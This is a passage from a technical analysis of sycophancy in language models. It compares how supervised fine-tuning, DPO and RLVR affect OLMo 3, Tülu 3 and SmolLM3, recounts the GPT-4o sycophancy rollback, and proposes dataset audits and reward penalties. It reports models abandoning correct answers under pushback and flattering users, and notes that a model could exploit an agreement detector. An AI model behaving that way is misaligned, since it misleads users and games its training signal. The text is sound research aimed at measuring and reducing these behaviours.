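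The change after DPO also depended on the form of pushback. Under simple pushback, the rate at which OLMo 3 gave way rose from 12.5% to 31.6%. When the user named a wrong option, it gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. One explanation is that this rate had little room to rise. The increase under simple pushback multiplied the odds of giving way by about 3.2, and the same factor applied to 97.5% would add less than two points.

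This can't explain the results for Tülu 3, which initially gave way 71.4% of the time when the user named a wrong option. Training on the Qwen responses lowered that rate to 59.7% but made the model give way more often under simple pushback. A developer who tested only one kind of pushback would therefore think the training had made Tülu 3 more sycophantic or less, depending on which kind they tested.

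Even among the 11 simple challenges, OLMo 3's rate before DPO ranged from zero to 65.4%. The questions were also unusually easy, because every model in the study had to answer them correctly. The averages are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they do not estimate how often OLMo 3 would give way to real users. The study also tested only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice factual questions, so it provides little evidence about flattery or personal advice.

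### How much is present before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tests OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, after every stage of training. On all three of its tests, a higher score means more sycophancy. The first, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. The second, on opinions, uses questions from Perez et al. (2022). The third averages four measures from *ELEPHANT*, which cover emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing.

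| Test | Model | Pre-training only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
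| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects, adding 27 to 35 points on social advice. It lowered the scores for rebuttals compared with the base models, but those scores remained above 50%.

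This is strong evidence that preference data are not the main source of sycophancy in these three models.

The stage after preference training can affect sycophancy more than preference training does. OLMo 3's score on opinions rose by 2.2 points after DPO and by another 11.7 after RLVR, even though RLVR is supposed to reward verifiable answers. On Blank and colleagues' test of simple pushback, RLVR changed the rate by only 1.4 points. A developer who tests for sycophancy only before and after preference training could miss a later increase like the one on opinions.

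*Don't Blame The Preferences* also measures how strongly the training data activates a direction associated with sycophancy. To find the direction, the researchers took 450 multiple-choice prompts in which a user states an opinion, and averaged the difference between the model's activations on the answer that agreed with the user and on the answer that didn't. Samples from the fine-tuning and preference datasets activated it to a similar degree on average, but OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs. For all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were fine-tuning datasets.

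The argument from volume is weaker than the test results. It depends on every example having a similar influence, but Blank and colleagues found that DPO had a much larger effect than fine-tuning on the chosen responses to the same prompts. The direction may also represent something other than sycophancy. One of the high-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 consists of math word problems about named people, such as a farmer weighing his cattle, where there is almost nothing for a response to agree with. When the researchers strengthened the direction inside OLMo 3, a judge's sycophancy rating rose only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100, although doing the same to the other two models had large effects.

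In all three preference datasets, the chosen responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, but the rebuttal scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 fell after preference training. An auditor therefore can't rely on this measure to predict how a preference dataset will change a model's behavior.

Preference training may still contribute indirectly to the sycophancy that appears after fine-tuning. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models, which had also gone through preference training. Their developers do not publish enough detail for outsiders to check whether the open models inherited sycophancy this way.

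### Why the two studies differ on OLMo 3

Both studies tested OLMo 3 7B before and after DPO. Blank and colleagues found that its rate more than doubled, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* found a rise of 3.3 points on rebuttals. The most likely reason for the difference is the wording of the pushback. Every SycEval rebuttal includes a wrong answer, and half also include a made-up argument or citation. In the main test by Blank and colleagues, the user never says what they think the answer is.

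Their secondary test does name a wrong option, and on that test the two studies agree much more closely. Both find that OLMo 3 was already highly sycophantic before DPO and changed little afterwards. They also agree on the direction of change for Tülu 3, which became less likely to give way after preference training. The large increase appears only when a user disputes an answer without offering another.

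Other differences in method probably contribute. SycEval presents half of its rebuttals in a note at the start of the question, before the model has answered. It uses free-text answers, while Blank and colleagues require a single-letter answer in the second turn. SycEval's average score for OLMo 3 also combines a rise from 46.9% to 53.5% on mathematics with a fall from 86.7% to 82.2% on medicine.

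The choice of test thus affects how much sycophancy is attributed to preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that, before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterward. On Blank and colleagues' main test, OLMo 3 had only about 40% of its later score at that stage. Both figures are correct for what they measure. A developer should decide which kinds of user cue matter in deployment before asking which stage of training is at fault.

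### An experiment on coverage

The published results contain one hint that coverage matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When other users judged that the poster was in the wrong, OLMo 3 accepted the poster's framing 87.7% of the time before DPO and 70.5% after. On general requests for advice, the rate fell less, from 89.5% to 81.1%. Neither measure is part of the average for social advice in the table above.

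In Dolci, responses that resist false views are usually preferred, but users almost never push back. After training on it, OLMo 3 became less willing to accept questionable framing in users' posts and more willing to abandon a correct answer under simple pushback. This would be expected if preference data improve how a model handles the cues they contain but leave it vulnerable to others. However, Qwen3-32B may simply question a user's framing more often than Qwen3-0.6B does, and OLMo 3 could have learned this from any prompt. OLMo 3 also became more likely to emotionally validate the people who wrote the posts, from 74.0% to 87.6%.

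Neither study varies only the share of opinionated prompts, which would be necessary to separate these explanations. The nearest comparison is between the two additional versions of Tülu 3 that Blank and colleagues trained. The rate under simple pushback was 27.0% with Tülu's own prompts and the Qwen responses, and 28.6% with Dolci's prompts and responses. The similarity suggests that changing the prompts matters less than changing the teachers. But only half of Dolci's responses came from the same two Qwen models, and Blank and colleagues do not report how many of Tülu's prompts are opinionated.

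In a simple version of the experiment, a developer could remove the 33,123 prompts that reveal a view from Dolci and train one model on the rest. A second model would train on Dolci with an equal number of neutral prompts removed instead, matched by topic, teacher and length. Both datasets would have the same size and similar responses, so a difference in sycophancy would suggest that the opinionated prompts caused it. This design needs no new data, but it can only measure the effect of the opinionated prompts already in Dolci. It can't test the effect of pushback, because Dolci contains hardly any.

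In a better design, the developer would write a neutral and an opinionated version of each prompt, as in the earlier Mount Everest example, and keep the same chosen and rejected responses for both. The developer could then train separate models on datasets that use the opinionated version in 0%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the pairs. Because the questions, responses and labels would be the same in every dataset, neither the teachers nor the topics could explain a difference between the models.

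Some of the added remarks would have to be correct, or the model might learn to contradict everyone who expresses a view. The ratio of correct to mistaken remarks should stay the same at 3%, 10% and 30%, since changing it would test something else. The developer should also repeat the experiment with a second pair of teachers that give way about equally often. If the opinionated prompts help only when the teachers are well matched, testing only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B would give a misleading result.

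Each condition needs several training runs. The margins of error that Blank and colleagues report, usually below one percentage point, reflect the number of questions and not the variation between runs. The tests should include mistaken premises, stated opinions and both forms of pushback. In some of them, the user should be right.

If coverage matters, sycophancy should fall as the share of opinionated prompts rises. It might fall only for the kinds of cue that the added prompts contain, and a developer would then have to cover each kind separately. If sycophancy stayed the same at every share, the developer would do better to change the teachers or the fine-tuning data.

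Because this experiment would still use labels known to be correct, it would show what a model can learn from good judgements on opinionated prompts, but not what happens when annotators favor agreement. To test that, the developer would have to give both versions of each prompt to annotators and train on whatever they choose. If the annotators favor agreement, adding opinionated prompts could make the model more sycophantic.

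## Adding the missing prompts and testing the result

If a preference dataset has no opinionated user prompts, a developer can't fix that by giving the existing pairs more weight. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also reports that deleting suspicious pairs did little to make OLMo 3 less sycophantic. The developer therefore has to find new prompts or change the reward, and then test the result on the kinds of prompts the dataset lacks.

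### Where new prompts can come from

Prompts sampled from deployment traffic have users' own wording, including half-stated views that a prompt writer might never think of. But the developer needs permission to use the conversations and has to label many neutral prompts to find the opinionated ones. The old responses may also be out of date, so a current model should write new ones. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI regenerated the last response in de-identified conversations from recent traffic, although it was looking for disallowed content, not sycophancy.

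Annotators can also write prompts that express their own sincere views, but then the developer has to decide who should judge the responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the responses, because someone with a misconception will prefer the answer that shares it. The paper doesn't test this, but a developer could by having both the person who wrote each prompt and someone else judge the same pairs of responses.

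Recruiting annotators with opposing opinions doesn't solve the problem. If left-wing and right-wing annotators each reward answers that match their own views, the dataset is politically balanced, but the reward model still learns to favor agreement.

The easiest method is to insert a user's view into existing prompts. In the Mount Everest example, the added view can be either the wrong answer or the right one. The labels stay correct, every pair is mixed, and the original prompt provides a neutral baseline. This works well for questions with a definite answer but less well for advice, where a new detail about the user can change which response is better.

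Generated prompts can cover combinations that are rare elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their SycoDrift messages from 210 combinations of content, persuasive tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority), stakes and openness to disagreement. They then had two judge models assess 210 of the messages without revealing the intended tactic. Both judges detected that tactic in 75.7% of the messages, but agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3%. A developer who requests a thousand flattering prompts may therefore get far fewer in which flattery is the main pressure on the assistant. Developers should label generated prompts as carefully as real ones.

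### An early result with synthetic prompts

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, added user views to prompts about claims whose truth they already knew. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. They then used a fixed template to introduce a user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and to ask the model for its own opinion. The user's view was unrelated to the truth of the claim, so the model couldn't improve its answers by copying it.

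Fine-tuning on these prompts made four Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, match the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often on survey questions about subjects such as politics and philosophy. This suggests that the training generalized, because every claim in the new data was clearly true or false. The three larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446.

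Wei and colleagues had to filter out every claim that a model misjudged when no user view was present. They reasoned that if a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the training answers will appear to agree with the user at random. One of the 62-billion-parameter models reached nearly perfect accuracy on the sums with the filter but behaved erratically without it. The smallest model ended up always agreeing with the false sums, with or without the filter, perhaps because it had been guessing all along. The same prompts can thus help one model and harm another, and a developer has to repeat the filtering for each model.

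These models are long out of date. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers to prompts that include user views can reduce sycophancy, but not that adding such prompts to a preference dataset would have the same effect.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These improvements are large, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the choice of prompts.

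In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of real conversations about relationships. Anthropic identified the situations in which this happened and generated prompts based on them to train later models. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. This suggests that new prompts don't have to cover every subject, although a comparison between two releases can't isolate the effect of the new data.

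New prompts are little use if the judgements on them reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions for a judge model that either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's grades. Training with the instructions that emphasized these values increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a developer who asks a judge model to reward "supportive" answers should check how it grades answers to users who are wrong.

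Blank and colleagues recommend that the chosen and rejected responses come from models that are about equally sycophantic, which in practice could mean having a judge select both from a large pool.

### How many pairs a slice needs

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. Suppose the agreeing response truly wins a share w of the mixed pairs, and the auditor wants to distinguish this from 50%. The required number of mixed pairs is

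n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For a win rate of 55%, n is about 780.

Not every prompt yields a mixed pair, so the auditor needs more prompts than this. In the Dolci counts by Blank and colleagues, 43% of the prompts with a false view gave a mixed pair, and such prompts made up 3.4% of the dataset. At these rates, the requirements are:

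| True win rate of the agreeing response | Mixed pairs | Prompts with a false view | Unselected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 11,500 | 339,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,830 | 54,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 450 | 13,400 |
| 70% | 47 | 110 | 3,200 |

An auditor can detect a win rate of 55% with 54,000 ordinary pairs, or with only 1,830 targeted prompts in which the user is wrong. If someone also writes the responses so that exactly one agrees with the user, 780 prompts are enough.

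These figures apply to a single slice. An auditor who tests ten slices and lowers the significance level to 0.5% to limit false alarms needs about 1,330 mixed pairs per slice to detect a 55% win rate.

Comparing opinionated prompts with neutral versions can require fewer judgements and is often more useful. To test whether a user's remark raises the share of annotators who choose a wrong answer from 5% to 10%, the auditor needs about 435 judgements on each version, with a different annotator for every judgement.

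The calculation gives the number of pairs needed to measure a preference, and training a model may take many more. For instance, a developer would need to add about 19,100 prompts to raise the share of false views in Dolci from 3.4% to 10%. It is unknown whether 10% would be enough, because the experiment varying this share has not been run yet.

### Why some users must be right

If every user in the added prompts is mistaken, the chosen response always contradicts the user. A model could then fit the data by checking each claim, or simply by disagreeing with anyone who makes one. The table shows how often each strategy would pick the chosen response, assuming that all the pairs are mixed and the judgements are correct:

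| Users who are right | Always agree | Always disagree | Check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% |

An even split between correct and mistaken users gives no advantage to a model that always agrees or always disagrees. The split should also hold within each topic and tone. If the mistaken users all ask about health and the correct ones all ask about arithmetic, the model can learn to disagree about health. If only the mistaken users sound confident, it could learn to disagree with confident users.

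Some evidence suggests that models withhold agreement from users who are right, and that common tests miss this. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presents a model with both sides of each claim. On factual topics, the model agreed with incorrect statements less than 6% of the time, but its agreement with correct ones ranged from 55% to 100%. A test with only mistaken users would have given it an excellent score. Testing both sides also helps avoid mistaking a consistent opinion for sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than films, and disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it apparently favored books whichever side the user took.

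The results on sums have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues tested their models only on incorrect sums, because in preliminary trials the models couldn't reliably recognize correct ones, even when the user gave no opinion. A model that had learned to reject every sum would therefore also have scored perfectly.

Neither study trained a model only on prompts from mistaken users, so it is uncertain how much a one-sided dataset would worsen the problem. A developer can find out by measuring wrongful agreement and wrongful disagreement separately, before and after adding the prompts.

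### Scoring the same answers with and without a view

A developer doesn't need the dataset's prompts to test whether a reward model favors answers that agree with the user. The developer can take a factual question with one right and one wrong answer, and have the reward model score both answers with and without a remark from the user.

Scores given under different prompts aren't directly comparable, because training determines only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The developer should therefore first subtract the right answer's score from the wrong answer's score under each prompt, and then compare these differences. Here is an example with invented scores:

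| Version of the Everest question | Score of "100 °C" | Score of "About 70 °C" | Difference | Predicted win rate of "100 °C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No view | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| User suggests 100 °C | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 45% |
| User suggests 70 °C | 0.1 | 2.6 | −2.5 | 8% |

The reward model gives the right answer the higher score in all three versions, so a test that only checked which answer scored higher wouldn't reveal a problem. But the mistaken remark moved the difference in scores 1.3 points towards the user's answer, and the correct remark moved it 1.0 point towards the user's answer, so this reward model rewards agreement. If both remarks had moved the difference away from the user's answer, it would be rewarding contradiction. Ideally, neither remark would have much effect, because a user's guess doesn't change the boiling point of water.

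The answers have to make sense under every version of the prompt. "You're right, it's 100 °C" would be an odd reply to a user who hadn't suggested anything, and the reward model might give it a lower score for that reason alone. Another version, with an irrelevant remark about as long as the user's opinion, can show whether the scores change merely because the prompt is longer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a related test of public reward models. The researchers used factual prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed an earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When a reward model picked the best of several responses, agreement increased with the number of candidates on that 30% to 40% and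 decreased on the other prompts.

The test had no version without the user's view, so some of the 30% to 40% may come from reward models that couldn't identify the right answer and would have scored the wrong one higher anyway.

DPO produces no separate reward model, but a developer can make the same comparison with the assistant's own answers. Either version of the test reveals a preference for agreement before release, even if the preference dataset contained no opinionated prompts, but it cannot show whether that preference came from the annotators or from earlier training.

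### Penalizing agreement directly

Instead of collecting new judgements, a developer can correct the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty, c, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false view. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

c = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / λ)

Here λ is the optimization pressure, m₁ is the average of e^(λr) over the base model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its other responses. The penalty multiplies each agreeing response's weight by e^(−λc), which lowers m₁ to m₀.

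In the previous section's example, training raised the rate of agreement from 40% to 52%. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the agreeing responses' advantage and keeps the rate at 40%. The paper proves that, of all models that meet this limit, the penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced. In theory, the developer therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learns from the reward model about other qualities.

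The guarantee covers only the increase from preference training, so a model that already agreed with mistaken users 40% of the time will still do so. This is a serious limitation if most sycophancy arises before that stage. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper suggests using a single value for all prompts that express a false view. This keeps the average rate from rising, but the rate on individual prompts can still rise or fall.

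The penalty replaces new preference judgements but not new prompts. It has no direct effect unless the reinforcement learning prompts include mistaken users and the developer knows which users are mistaken. If the developer applied it to every opinionated prompt, it would also punish the assistant for agreeing with users who are right.

Training also needs an automatic detector of agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, if the detector looks for explicit endorsement, a response could avoid detection by saying how many days to take antibiotics for a cold without saying that they work. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* doesn't test the penalty in training, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. This reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several responses.

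### The GPT-4o rollback

General release tests can miss even severe sycophancy. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

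Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

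The case shows why a developer needs a dedicated measure of sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so a test based on their approval can reward the behavior it is meant to detect. The case does not show that a shortage of opinionated prompts causes sycophancy. Users who rate ChatGPT's answers are judging replies to their own messages, many of which presumably contain opinions, so more of this data could have made the problem worse.

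### What to report for each slice

An auditor should report every slice separately, with its share of the prompts, its number of mixed pairs, its agreement gap and an interval that shows the uncertainty. Here is how such a table could look for Dolci, using the counts by Blank and colleagues and Wilson intervals calculated from them:

| Slice | Share of prompts | Mixed pairs | Agreeing response wins (95% interval) | Agreement gap | Assessment |
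|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False view | 3.4% | 3,761 | 10.6% (9.7–11.6%) | −0.371 | favors correction |
| True view | 2.2% | 1,481 | 87.3% (85.5–88.9%) | +0.253 | favors agreement, as it should |
| Unverifiable view | 2.2% | 822 | 49.6% (46.2–53.0%) | +0.026 | no strong preference |
| Factual correction by the user | 0.004% | 0 | none | none | not assessable |
| Stated identity | not counted | not counted | not counted | not counted | not measured |

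The last two rows have different problems. None of the 11 factual corrections paired a response that gave way with one that held firm. Dolci may well contain enough pairs for stated identities, but nobody has labelled them.

The agreement gap needs an interval too. If each response is labelled as either agreeing with the user or not, the standard error of the gap is √((m − g²)/n), where n is the number of pairs in the slice, m is the share of those pairs that are mixed, and g is the gap. For the earlier example of 200 opinionated pairs, with m = 0.5 and g = 0.30, the interval is about 0.21 to 0.39. The auditor should also publish the labelling rules, the labeller's error rates and, where possible, each slice's share of real traffic.

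A minimum size for each slice prevents overconfident conclusions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues print "n/a" for any slice with 100 comparisons or fewer. This rule is easy to apply, but ties count toward the total. A better rule is to decide, before seeing the results, the smallest preference that would matter, and then require enough mixed pairs to detect it.

A slice below the minimum can still reveal a serious problem, as the 40 mixed pairs in the earlier example did when compared with neutral prompts. The auditor should report such a problem despite the small sample. "Not assessable" is the right label when the interval includes both the neutral rate and a rate high enough to worry the developer.
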